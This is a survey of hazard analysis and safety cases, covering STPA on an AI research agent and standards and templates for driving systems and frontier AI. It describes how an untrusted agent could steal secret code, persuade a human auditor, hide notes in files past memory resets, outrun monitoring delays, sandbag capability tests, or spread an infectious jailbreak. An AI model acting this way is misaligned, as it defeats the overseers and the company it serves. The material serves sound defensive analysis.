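*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyses an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent writes code, runs experiments, changes files in the company's local store and browses the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The scenario comes from *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025). *AI control* means using safeguards to stop a model from causing harm even if it tries to. The threat is that the agent sends the company's secret code to outsiders.

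Several safeguards surround the agent. A less capable model, which the company trusts not to scheme, checks the agent's work, and so does a second copy of the agent. A human auditor inspects suspicious results. The scaffold erases the agent's memory between tasks. A group of developers called the blue team maintains these safeguards and can shut down the deployment.

Mylius identified six losses and 18 hazards, and concentrated on one of each: the loss of intellectual property, and the agent transmitting sensitive data to outsiders. He then asked the four questions about the commands in the control structure. The blue team might fail to shut down the deployment during a theft, shut it down when no theft has occurred, act too late, or keep it shut for too long. From the full list he chose four unsafe control actions that illustrate different kinds of cause, and wrote a loss scenario for each:

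| Unsafe control action | Loss scenario | One of the causes |
|---|---|---|
| The blue team shuts down the deployment too late | Under pressure to finish important research, the team only increases monitoring | Security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown |
| The scaffold's memory reset does not work | A software bug leaves part of the memory intact | Nothing checks that the memory is gone |
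| The scaffold requests an audit, and the auditor approves malicious code | The agent has persuaded the auditor | The agent can send persuasive text to the auditor |
| The agent stores notes in the company's files | Small changes to permitted files carry information past the memory reset | The automated code review does not look for frequent small changes |

Only the memory reset involves a software bug. The late shutdown has nothing to do with the model's abilities, so testing the model alone would never reveal it.

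Mylius calls the causes he found novel, but he does not compare them with the original safety case to show which ones it lacked. Korbak and colleagues had not meant their sketch to be exhaustive, so finding more causes in the same scenario is weak evidence that STPA does better than a careful informal analysis. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might produce similar results.

His study has other limits. It covers only the period after deployment, and he worked from a published scenario, without access to a running system. His hazards may be too narrow. The four he gives as examples all describe something the agent does, whereas Leveson and Thomas want hazards that describe the whole system. If the hazard were "secret code leaves the company", the analyst would also have to consider a leak through the monitoring model or a careless employee.

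Mylius expects companies to object that STPA is slow and expensive. In reply he cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in a service. Google concluded that doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot is encouraging about the cost, but the conclusion about incidents is Google's own judgement in hindsight, and it concerns the reliability of a service, not the behaviour of an AI model.

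### From a loss to evidence

In an appendix, Mylius shows how to turn the results of STPA into a safety case in the claims, arguments, evidence (CAE) notation. The top claim is that the system is safe to deploy in a stated context. The author supports it by going through the losses, then the hazards behind each loss, the control actions that prevent each hazard, the ways in which each control action could be unsafe, and the loss scenarios behind each of those. At the bottom is evidence that a mitigation is in place or that the system meets a safety requirement. For the late shutdown, the line runs as follows:

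- **Claim 1:** The research agent is safe to deploy inside the company.
  - **Argument:** Take each unacceptable loss in turn.
    - **Claim 2:** The company does not lose its intellectual property.
      - **Argument:** Take each hazard that could cause this loss.
        - **Claim 3:** The agent does not transmit sensitive data to outsiders.
          - **Argument:** Take each control action that prevents this, and each way it could be unsafe.
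            - **Claim 4:** After an attempted theft, the blue team shuts down the deployment in time.
              - **Argument:** Take each loss scenario that could delay the shutdown.
                - **Claim 5:** Commercial pressure does not delay the shutdown.
                  - **Evidence:** A rule that lets the security officer on duty stop the agent without asking research managers, and records of unannounced drills during busy weeks.

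The evidence is invented, because Mylius names none for this line. The rule would show that the officer has the authority, and the drills would show whether officers use it when a deadline is near.

Claim 4 also needs a number for "in time", like the 200 milliseconds for the brake. If the secret code takes up 10 gigabytes and the agent can send 10 megabytes per second, the agent could copy all of it in about 17 minutes. Carlucci and colleagues question whether the 30-minute monitoring delay in the published material they studied is short enough, given how fast agents act. With that delay, the code in this example would be gone before the alert arrived. If the company limited outgoing traffic to 100 kilobytes per second, the copying would take about 28 hours and the blue team could stop it. But a one-megabyte file describing a new training method would still get out in ten seconds. No drill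 can show that the shutdown is fast enough to protect that file, so the company must block the transfer itself.

This pattern makes changes easier to manage. If the company gives the agent a new tool, the author can look up which control actions the tool affects and revise the claims that depend on them. Mylius also says the pattern can build confidence that the case has not missed a cause. But every "take each" step in the example relies on a complete list, as the garage door's case did.

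### Threat models and capability thresholds

Developers of frontier models have organised much of their safety work around threat models and capability thresholds. A *threat model* describes who or what could cause a particular harm, and how. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which the developer has promised to take further precautions. For example, a developer might promise tighter security once a model can do, unaided, research that would take an expert a week.

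The threat model and the threshold each cover part of hazard analysis. The threat model describes a harm and a route to it, and the threshold marks the point at which an AI model becomes able to follow that route. According to Mylius, some developers' safety frameworks in 2025 mentioned workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasts, but none described a systematic way of finding hazards. A company may have such a method without publishing it.

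In other industries, engineers keep a *hazard log*, a running record of each hazard and what they are doing about it. The table compares the invented threshold with a possible log entry for the research agent:

| | Capability threshold | Entry in a hazard log |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The model can do a week of expert research unaided | The agent transmits secret code to outsiders |
| Causes | Not recorded, or left to a separate threat model | Late shutdown, failed memory reset, persuaded auditor |
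| Consequences | The general kind of harm that the company fears | Lost intellectual property, damaged reputation, fines, breach of contract |
| Severity | High enough to justify a threshold | A rating for each consequence, with reasons |
| Responsible control | A set of precautions for any model above the threshold | The blue team's shutdown, with a named person and a time limit |
| Evidence | Tests of the model's abilities | Tests of the control, such as drills |

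One advantage of thresholds is that a developer can test a model's abilities before anyone knows how customers will use it. If the model clearly lacks the ability to cause a certain harm, there is little reason to analyse every way the harm could occur. Thresholds also direct attention to the few worst outcomes. Mylius agrees that if threat modelling has already identified hazards of particular concern, safety work should concentrate on those and not try to cover everything.

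Tests of a model can miss growing risks because a system can become more dangerous while its model, and so its test scores, stay the same. Carlucci and colleagues describe how this might happen to a coding agent. Staff grant more and more exceptions to its permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while the agent produces more code. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken the safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues derived this pattern from public documents and have not confirmed that it occurs.

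They also searched published safety frameworks, company reports and regulations for who is responsible for each control action. The documents named no person or team to carry out four of the actions, including reporting incidents and pausing or restricting a deployment, although they did name someone who could expand a deployment. These roles may exist inside the companies. A hazard log would have to name who holds them, and an outside reviewer could then ask whether that person has the necessary authority.

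Developers can combine the two approaches. The scenario in which the agent persuades the auditor depends on the agent's ability to persuade, so the developer has a reason to test that ability and perhaps to set a threshold for it. The bug in the memory reset does not depend on how capable the model is, so the developer should fix it whatever the model scores.

### The problem of completeness

Leveson and Thomas describe their four kinds of unsafe control action as "provably complete", but the proof covers only the list of kinds. If the control structure diagram omits a contractor who can change the agent's permissions, the analysts will never check that contractor's actions against the list. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts with the same documents would probably draw a different control structure and find different hazards.

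Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, report that in every evaluation comparing it with older methods on the same system, STPA found all the causal scenarios the older methods found, and many more. Teikari, in a 2014 review for the Finnish research centre VTT, reports more cautiously that in some systems STPA found faults that traditional methods had missed.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, obtained a result less favourable to STPA. They studied a system that warns a driver of an imminent collision and brakes if the driver does not react. They compared an earlier STPA of this system with a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts consider how each component could fail. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA produced 21. Of the 30 distinct hazards, both methods found 11, STPA alone found 11 and FMEA alone found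 8. (Sulaman and colleagues count 13 shared hazards, because two of the STPA hazards each cover two from the FMEA list.) STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for delayed or missing signals between components. Neither method found a hazard due to human error, perhaps because the system involves little human input.

This does not strictly contradict Leveson and Thomas, because they count causal scenarios, while Sulaman and colleagues count hazards. But an analyst who used only STPA would have missed eight hazards on a fairly simple system. Similarly, the brake study had one hazard that only HAZOP found.

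A technique ecologists use to count animals can also give a rough estimate, from the overlap between the two lists, of how many hazards both methods missed. STPA found 11 of the 19 distinct hazards that FMEA found, or 58%. If the 22 hazards STPA found are also 58% of all the hazards there are, the total is 38, eight more than the 30 on the lists. Sulaman and colleagues did not make this estimate, which assumes that the two analyses were independent and that every hazard was equally easy to find. Some hazards are hard to find by any method, so the true total is probably higher.

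The usual advice is therefore to combine methods. Carlucci and colleagues applied two methods besides STPA to their coding agent. They used systems-theoretic early concept analysis, which examines a description of a planned system for gaps, and found the missing roles in the published frameworks. They also used the functional resonance analysis method, which traces how ordinary variations in work can add up, and found the gradual weakening of safeguards. They also found that a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside its code may check the code against the explanation instead of judging it independently. However, functional resonance analysis assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it would not cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

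Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a fixed form for loss scenarios, like the one that already exists for unsafe control actions, partly so that reviewers can check whether any are missing. Mylius adds that small, well-defined steps make it easier to give some of the analysis to language models, which could work through far more combinations than a human team. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to suggest loss scenarios, and caution that its suggestions can skew which scenarios people consider.

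An AI tool that performs hazard analysis can introduce hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one such tool. The hazards it identifies include a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report that is emailed before anyone has resolved its errors.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest borrowing from nuclear engineering, where designers choose *design basis events* instead of trying to list every possible event. These are the worst credible cases of each type, such as the largest tsunami that could plausibly reach the plant. A plant that withstands this wave will also withstand smaller ones. They concede that it may be difficult to find a set of events that covers enough for AI. Requests to a language model have no obvious scale, like the height of a wave, that would identify the worst one.

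Experience after release can fill some of the remaining gaps. Mylius proposes comparing each reported incident with the loss scenarios, since an incident that matches none of them reveals a flaw in the analysis. This works well for harms from which a company can recover, but less well for the loss of secret information, which Mylius studied and which Bloomfield and Rushby give as an example of a harm that cannot be undone.

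## Requirements and tests for systems with learned components

Once analysts have listed the hazards, engineers turn the list into requirements and tests. For the hydraulic brake, they could break each safety goal into requirements for sensors, valves and programs that they understood in detail. This does not work for a camera system that must recognise pedestrians, because nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like. Engineers instead train a neural network on many labelled images until its answers mostly match the labels. The trained network is a *learned component* of the car.

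### What changes when engineers train a part

A learned component has no complete specification. A driving instructor can tell a pupil to watch out for pedestrians and trust the pupil to know what counts as one, but engineers would have to spell out whether "pedestrian" covers a man in a wheelchair, a child on a sledge or a figure on a poster. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) call the difference between what people intend and what engineers manage to write down a "semantic gap". They consider it very hard to write even a credible set of requirements for a system that works in an open environment such as a street.

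In practice, the training data take the place of the missing requirements. If no training image shows a wheelchair, the network is not trained to handle wheelchairs, even though nobody decided that it should ignore them. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure that might work less well for women because 93.6% of its training data came from men. Labelling also matters. A model for diagnosing eye disease made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled their disagreements about each image than when the label was their majority vote. Because accidents are rare, ordinary data contain few examples of the situations that matter most for safety.

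A learned component can also cause harm when nothing is broken, for example by failing to detect a woman in a dark coat at dusk. ISO 26262 does not cover this case, just as it does not cover a radar that mistakes a metal sign for a lorry.

### ISO 21448: hazards without a malfunction

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF). It addresses *functional insufficiencies*, which are weaknesses in what a system can do even when it works as designed. A *triggering condition* is a circumstance that makes such a weakness dangerous, such as a low sun behind a pedestrian. The standard includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks.

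*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure in ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, as a loop. Engineers analyse the risks and look for triggering conditions. If the system responds badly to one of these conditions, they change the function, for example by adding a second sensor or lowering the speed at which the system may operate. They then verify the system in known hazardous scenarios. In validation, they search for unknown hazardous scenarios, add any they find to the known list and repeat the loop. They may stop when they judge that the car is unlikely enough to meet an unknown hazardous scenario.

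Validation is harder than for the brake because engineers must also estimate how many hazardous scenarios their list is missing.

### ISO/PAS 8800, clause by clause

In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less formal agreement than a full international standard. This one addresses the risk of unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by hardware errors, systematic errors or *output insufficiencies* in AI elements. An output insufficiency is an inadequate output from a model, such as a missed pedestrian. The specification concentrates on machine learning. It covers the vehicle's interactions with AI outside the vehicle, but not the development of that AI.

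The engineering starts in clause 9, which covers deriving AI safety requirements. Engineers refine the requirements that the vehicle-level work has assigned to the AI system. They define more precisely which inputs the system must handle, limit how often its outputs may be insufficient, and choose metrics and thresholds.

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) derive limits on the input conditions for a self-parking car from the requirement that it must not collide with pedestrians unless it is standing still. They used a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) and a fault tree to trace a collision back to conditions that can cause the object detector or the brakes to fail, such as fog, dim light and a wet surface. They then gave these conditions measurable limits, defining heavy rain, for example, as at least 0.77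 centimetres per hour. The limits are part of the car's *operational design domain* (ODD), the set of conditions in which it is designed to work.

They then used an algorithm to refine the limits from simulated drives, and some of the resulting rules look wrong. One pair of rules allows the car to drive faster than 56 km/h in heavy rain if visibility is at most 2.6 kilometres, but not if the air is clearer. Clearer air should not make a detector worse, and 56 km/h is unusually fast for a car looking for a parking space. The rules may reflect which drives the simulator produced. If an engineer copied them into the requirements, the limits would be precise and traceable but probably wrong.

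Clause 11 treats a dataset much like a part of the car. Engineers write requirements for it, design it, build it, verify and validate it, and maintain it. They also analyze the data for safety, which *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes as a search for gaps that could affect the system's safety. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that reviewers check whether each dataset requirement traces back to a requirement on the AI system. A reader could then trace the inclusion of photographs taken at dusk back to the hazard of hitting a pedestrian.

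Clause 12 covers tests at three levels: the AI component alone, the AI system after integration, and the safety validation of the AI system. It also compares virtual with physical testing. Clause 13, on safety analysis, allows engineers to work from test results as well as from the design. For example, if a detector misses children more often than adults, they would check whether the training data contained too few children or the camera's resolution is too low, then revise the data or the requirements.

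Clause 8 covers the assurance argument, the reasoning for why all this evidence is enough. Separate subclauses address the kinds of evidence, how numerical targets relate to qualitative arguments, and how to evaluate the finished argument. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that the specification treats the argument as work for the system's entire life cycle.

ISO wrote ISO/PAS 8800 for use with ISO 26262. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates a battery's charge, describes how the work is divided between them. Engineers working at the vehicle level set safety requirements for the AI system, and what they learn about the AI system may lead them to change the vehicle's safety concept. The final validation under ISO/PAS 8800 checks that the AI system meets its assigned requirements when it is part of the larger system.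 However well the network scores, the carmaker must still test whether the whole car achieves its safety goals, through integration and validation under clauses 7 and 8 of ISO 26262-4.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that existing standards do not provide this conversion for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. An engineer may therefore have a careful procedure for meeting a detection rate but no sound reason for choosing that rate.

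ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the safety of automated driving systems as a whole. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI for all industries. ISO and the IEC have worked on a specification to follow it, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

### AMLAS and SACE

ISO/PAS 8800 calls for an argument, and the University of York offers templates for writing one. AMLAS, the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, covers a single learned component in six stages:

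1. Identify the safety requirements that the system-level work has assigned to the component.
2. Translate them into requirements that engineers can measure on a model.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify it on data that played no part in training.
6. Integrate it into the system and test the system against its safety requirements.

Each stage ends with a piece of argument in GSN, and the pieces together form the component's safety case. In the second stage, Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on general accuracy. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph or as 70 mph counts as one error in either case, but reading it as 70 mph is far more dangerous.

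York's companion method, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments, 2022), covers the complete autonomous system in its surroundings. It also builds its argument from GSN templates. The component's case fits into the system's case as follows, with the claims simplified:

- **Claim:** The vehicle is acceptably safe in its environment. *(SACE)*
  - **Claim:** The safety requirements assigned to the learned component are the right ones. *(SACE)*
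  - **Claim:** The learned component satisfies these requirements in its environment. *(The top claim of AMLAS)*
    - **Claim:** The trained model satisfies them. *(Stages 2 to 5)*
    - **Claim:** The component still satisfies them inside the vehicle. *(Stage 6)*

AMLAS assumes that the requirements are right. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the safety case for the overall system must supply the argument and evidence for it. A company that used AMLAS without a safety case for the whole system would leave the assumption unsupported.

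The sixth stage goes well beyond testing a model and includes requirements that make sense only for the assembled system. For example, whether a network meets a time limit depends on the computer that runs it. The engineers list the errors they expect from the network and design the rest of the system to tolerate them. If a pedestrian vanishes from the network's output for a few images, the car can assume that the person is still there. The guidance recommends testing the actual system wherever possible, or at least its real hardware connected to a simulator. Simulators often leave out effects such as reflections that confuse a laser sensor.

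AMLAS mainly addresses *supervised learning*, in which a model learns from labelled examples and engineers stop training it before release. It also needs safety requirements from a known system, which the developer of a general-purpose language model doesn't have. York's later BIG argument addresses this problem.

### A pedestrian, from the vehicle down and back up

Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system they built with Swedish industrial partners and published with its safety case. SMIRK exists only in a simulator, and they stress that nobody should install it in a real car. Its top-level requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

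A HARA workshop identified two hazards. The system may miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It may also brake for something other than a pedestrian, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. This too can be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance of counteracting it. Both hazards led to requirements on the learned component.

A radar first looks for objects in the car's path. When one is less than four seconds from a collision, the network examines the camera image to decide whether it is a pedestrian. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which is why most of the requirements apply within 80 metres. A second model rejects images that do not resemble the training data. In the table, the requirements on the left come from SMIRK, and the tests on the right, including an invented track test, show how a carmaker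 could check them from the bottom up.

| Level | Requirement, going down | Test, going up |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent | On a track, drive at a moving dummy, then at a traffic cone |
| Learned component | Recognise pedestrians less than four seconds away and reject unfamiliar input | Run the component with the radar and brakes in complete scenarios |
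| Network performance | 93% accuracy within 80 m, at most 7% missed within 50 m, at most one false alarm per 1,000 images | Measure the rates on images kept apart from training |
| Data | Every type of pedestrian in the ODD, at 10 to 100 m, from standing still to running | Check the dataset against each requirement |

Borg and colleagues simulated eight human figures in 616 scenarios each, 4,928 in total, varying the figures' speed, direction and distance. They trained the network on three adult figures and kept a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker for the final verification, so the network could pass only if it had learned something more general than the appearance of three adults. The non-pedestrian examples were much poorer. They were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders in 100 scenarios, whereas a real camera would capture dogs, plastic bags and advertising posters.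 Borg and colleagues report that simulated data especially limit the value of such negative examples.

The detection rates also refer to single images, so they do not show how often the network would miss a pedestrian altogether. The camera takes ten images per second. With full braking at 1 g, a car travelling at 70 km/h needs about 20 metres to stop, so the network sees around 30 images between the first radar warning and the last moment to brake. Misses are unlikely to be random across these images. The network may miss a pedestrian in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge in all 30, whereas if it missed 7% of images at random, it would almost certainly recognise the pedestrian in time.

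Another of SMIRK's requirements limits such runs of errors. The network must miss a pedestrian no more than once in at least 99% of sequences of five consecutive images. This is stricter than the 93% detection requirement. A network that missed 7% of images at random would fail, because it would miss two or more in about 4% of sequences. To pass, it would have to reduce its miss rate to roughly 3%, or to about 1% if all its misses concerned the same few pedestrians.

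Borg and colleagues took the 93% figure from a worked example in AMLAS and then checked by experiment that it suited SMIRK. They did not derive it from the number of pedestrians that the system may fail to brake for, so the conversion from vehicle risk to error rates described above is missing here too, although the project documented everything else with great care. A carmaker could instead decide how many failed stops are tolerable and count them in tests of complete approaches to a pedestrian, which include the full effect of consecutive errors.

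The requirement also became narrower between levels, from any pedestrian at the vehicle level to only upright pedestrians at the network level, so SMIRK is not designed to recognise somebody who has fallen on the road. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but a tester who worked only from the network's requirements would use a standing dummy, while one working from the hazard would also test with the dummy lying down. Similarly, SMIRK's ODD contains no other traffic, so tests within it can measure how often ghost braking occurs but not what happens to a car behind.

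Two formal inspections gave some protection against such omissions. The reviewers first worked separately, and the overlap between their findings gave an estimate of how much work remained, a technique ecologists use to count animals. The inspection of the system requirements added demands that the network recognise pedestrians of any size and of any appearance. The system had only one function, performed in clear daylight on an empty country road with at most one pedestrian, yet Borg and colleagues found that its learned component alone needed a large safety case, supported by 34 separate documents and datasets.

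### Cases for the whole driverless vehicle

If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver may still have time to brake. A driverless car has no such backup, and its safety case must also cover the decisions a driver would have made. UL 4600, published in 2020, is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, including driverless vehicles. It mainly provides a long series of prompts for checking whether the developer has considered particular dangers and weaknesses in the argument, and it does not prescribe a design or a test. It also calls for independent assessment and for *safety performance indicators*, measurements that would reveal during operation that a claim in the case is false.

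Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, offer a template for a case that complies with UL 4600. They work for Edge Case Research, a company that helps manufacturers with such cases and therefore has a commercial interest in the method. Their top claim is that the *autonomous driver*, the system that steers the vehicle in place of a person, is safe enough for its ODD. Three branches support it:

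- **Live It Right:** The organisations that build and run the vehicle manage safety responsibly.
- **Engineer It Right:** The developers have identified the hazards, designed measures against them, verified these measures and validated that they work.
- **Operate It Right:** The restrictions on operation are in place, and failures occur no more often than the developers predicted.

In the engineering branch, the developers draw a fault tree for each hazard and assign a share of the acceptable risk to each cause. This is one way to do the conversion that SMIRK lacked. The developers first estimate the shares, then correct them with data from simulation and road tests. Some measures lie outside the software. For example, a company might keep its vehicles away from schools until it has better evidence of how they behave around children.

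The case covers far more than a trained model, but its published part is mostly about procedure. One of its claims is "Our Safety Verification activities conform with MIL-STD-882E", the US military's standard for system safety. A company could support this claim by auditing its own procedures, without showing how the vehicle performed in any test. Wagner and Carlan published the top nine levels of the argument and expect each company to cite its own evidence below them. An assessor would have to check that evidence to find out whether anyone tested the complete vehicle against its hazards.

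Even this case does not cover the entire vehicle, because the autonomous driver depends on brakes, steering and sensors that have their own safety cases. Wagner and Carlan propose an *interface* between cases that lists each case's assumptions and guarantees. For example, the autonomous driver's case might assume that the car can always brake at 0.8 g, while the brakes' case guarantees this only on dry roads. Each case could be sound on its own, yet the car could still hit a pedestrian in the rain. An interface would expose the mismatch before anyone drove the car.

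### A car that takes instructions

Some experimental driving systems also accept instructions in ordinary language, which creates hazards that SMIRK did not have. For example, a passenger might tell the car to reverse while somebody is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) studies SimLingo, a research vision–language–action (VLA) system that combines camera images with language and produces driving actions and explanations.

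Their approach starts with a HARA of SimLingo. They listed five functions, including reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, such as crossing an intersection, overtaking and reversing. After rating the hazards and setting safety goals, they described what should happen when the car receives a safe instruction, a step that an ordinary HARA does not have.

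From this analysis they built two reusable GSN patterns, one for arguing that the system rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Each pattern divides its main goal by driving situation, because an instruction to turn left may be harmless on one road and deadly on another. Engineers then follow an algorithm to choose patterns and further divide the goals until concrete evidence can support each one.

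The link from hazards to goals is looser here than in ISO 26262. Several of the top goals restate functions of the system, such as processing the camera's information properly. Such goals identify a part of the car but not the harm the car must prevent. Yu and colleagues justify the goal of accepting safe instructions partly by the need to avoid penalty points, which matter for scoring in a simulator but not for a passenger's safety. They also give safe instructions no risk rating, although ignoring one can be dangerous, for instance when a passenger shouts "stop" because a child that the camera has missed is running into the road.

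Evidence is the least developed part of the study. Yu and colleagues discuss no test results for either of the two central goals, rejecting dangerous instructions and accepting safe ones. They mention that systems of this type do well on a public benchmark in the CARLA driving simulator, but that benchmark measures how well a system drives a set route, and a good score would not show that the system refuses an instruction to reverse into a pedestrian. To support the first goal, testers would have to give SimLingo dangerous instructions in all nine situations, in many wordings, and record what the car did. To support the second, they would need cases like the passenger's shout, in which the car has to act on the instruction rather than on what its camera shows.

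## Safety-case templates for frontier AI

SMIRK does one job on one kind of road, but a company that releases a general-purpose model cannot describe the model's task or operating conditions so narrowly. Most templates for frontier AI therefore start from a short list of disasters that the release must not cause. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues worked out what the arguments inside a safety case could look like in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, one of the two proposals that started the approach in 2024. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute then used these arguments to build more detailed templates, which set out the claims and their order and leave blanks for the developer's evidence.

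### From a deployment to a list of disasters

The top claim in the 2024 framework is that an *AI macrosystem* is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a given setting and period. The macrosystem includes models, other software and people. One example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4, together with the contractors who review flagged outputs and the procedures for narrowing the deployment. A catastrophe is devastation above a chosen severity, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. "Unlikely" means the probability stays below a limit such as 0.1%.

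Clymer and colleagues get from this claim to evidence in six steps:

1. Define the macrosystem and the decision, such as giving 1,000 test users access through a chat window.
2. Specify unacceptable outcomes. One is that a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, leave the company's servers.
3. Justify assumptions that do not depend on how the AI behaves, such as that outsiders cannot steal the weights without its help.
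4. Divide the macrosystem into subsystems, such as one copy of the model and the program that monitors it.
5. Assess whether any subsystem could cause an unacceptable outcome alone.
6. Assess whether several subsystems could cause one together.

The developer specifies hazards in step 2 and looks for their causes in steps 5 and 6. The framework is modelled partly on failure mode and effects analysis, but it has no set procedure for finding the unacceptable outcomes. Clymer and colleagues recognise that safety arguments can omit threats without reviewers noticing. They therefore recommend that independent experts write a *risk case* arguing that the system is dangerous, and that regulators weigh it against the safety case, as in a trial.

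In step 5, if each of *n* subsystems had an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a million copies, each with a one-in-a-million chance, that is 63%. Clymer and colleagues consider this formula misleading, partly because a developer who catches a failed attempt will react to it. Suppose the developer shuts everything down after catching the first attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s* and the developer catches it with probability *c*, the chance that one succeeds before any is caught is *s* / (*s* + *c*). If *s* is 1% and *c* is 19%, both invented values, the result is 5%, however long the attempts continue.

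The formula assumes nobody learns from an unnoticed attempt, so the framework suggests allowing some practice attempts before measuring the success rate. The formula also assumes that staff carry out the shutdown after catching an attempt. Catching it achieves nothing if they hesitate, as the blue team did in Mylius's scenario.

Step 6 deals with dangers that no single copy poses alone. In an *infectious jailbreak*, for example, an attacker writes an input that makes one model misbehave and pass the same input on to others. A developer might argue that the copies have different weaknesses, or that it can quarantine infected ones in time. Clymer and colleagues think it would be difficult to train a thousand AI systems to attack a mock company together, so they suggest indirect estimates, such as measuring how the quality of dangerous research changes as 10, 100 and then 1,000 systems work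 on it. The framework covers the whole deployment, but its evidence is least direct for how the parts interact.

The developer may also attach a probability to every claim and combine the probabilities into one estimate of risk. A limit of 0.1% is demanding. If the top claim depends on 20 claims, all of which must be true, each can have only about a 0.005% chance of being false.

### Arguing that the model is not capable enough

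Clymer and colleagues describe several kinds of argument for assessing subsystems. An *inability argument* is that the AI is not capable of causing the harm in any realistic setting. Other arguments rely on restrictions and monitoring that would stop a model even if it tried to cause harm. A *trustworthiness argument* is that the AI could cause the harm but reliably behaves well, and a *deference argument* relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to begin with inability arguments and turn to the others as models became more capable.

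To make an inability argument, a red team first lists strategies that a user or an AI system could follow to cause the unacceptable outcome. It then designs *proxy tasks*, which are safe tasks that a model would have to be able to do to carry out the strategy. For example, one strategy is for an AI system to copy itself across the internet and earn money. The proxy task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. If the model cannot do that, it presumably cannot support itself online.

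A model might fail a task because the testers prompted it badly or because it is deliberately hiding its ability. The testers therefore fine-tune it on examples of people doing the task and test it again. Even this can miss an ability, such as when the examples show only one way of doing the task and the model would succeed in another. Better scaffolding may also make the model more capable after release. The developer should therefore show a *margin of safety*, meaning that the model also fails at much easier versions of the task.

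Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, apply this reasoning to cyberattacks. Their top claim is that a model lacks capabilities that would pose an unacceptable cyber risk. They begin with risk models, which describe how an attacker might use the AI, then derive proxy tasks and connect these to test results. In CAE notation, one branch of such a case might run as follows, with invented wording:

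- **Claim 1:** The model does not create an unacceptable cyber risk.
  - **Argument:** Take each risk model in turn. *(Hazards enter here.)*
    - **Claim 2:** The model cannot guide a beginner through a break-in at a company.
      - **Argument:** A model that could do this would also pass the following proxy tasks.
        - **Claim 3:** The model fails these tasks, even with fine-tuning and good tools.
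          - **Evidence:** Results of the capability tests.

The evidence comes from the model, usually in a version that no customer will use. This is reasonable for a claim that the model lacks a capability, because a model that cannot do something after fine-tuning and with the best tools available is unlikely to be able to do it as part of a more restricted product.

The argument under Claim 2 is the hardest to support. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a proxy task that requires a model to answer more than half of a set of questions about bioweapons correctly. A model that scored 45% would fail, but it might still give a terrorist the one fact he lacked. Feakins and colleagues criticise Goemans and colleagues for a similar gap between evidence and claim. The cyber template puts evidence directly beneath a claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument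 for why that evidence should be enough.

Even a sound inability argument covers only harms that require the missing ability. A coding agent may be too weak to plan a cyberattack but still delete a customer's files by mistake. The argument also fails once a newer model passes the proxy tasks. Clymer and colleagues expected this to happen with useful models, because a system able to automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. Google DeepMind has nevertheless based a published safety case about scheming on an inability argument.

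### Arguing that safeguards make misuse too difficult

A developer whose model could help an attacker needs evidence about its safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and banning accounts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) provides a template whose top claim is that the safeguards reduce the risk of misuse of an AI assistant to a low level. According to *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*, the evidence combines threat models, red-teaming and the organisation's plans for responding to problems.

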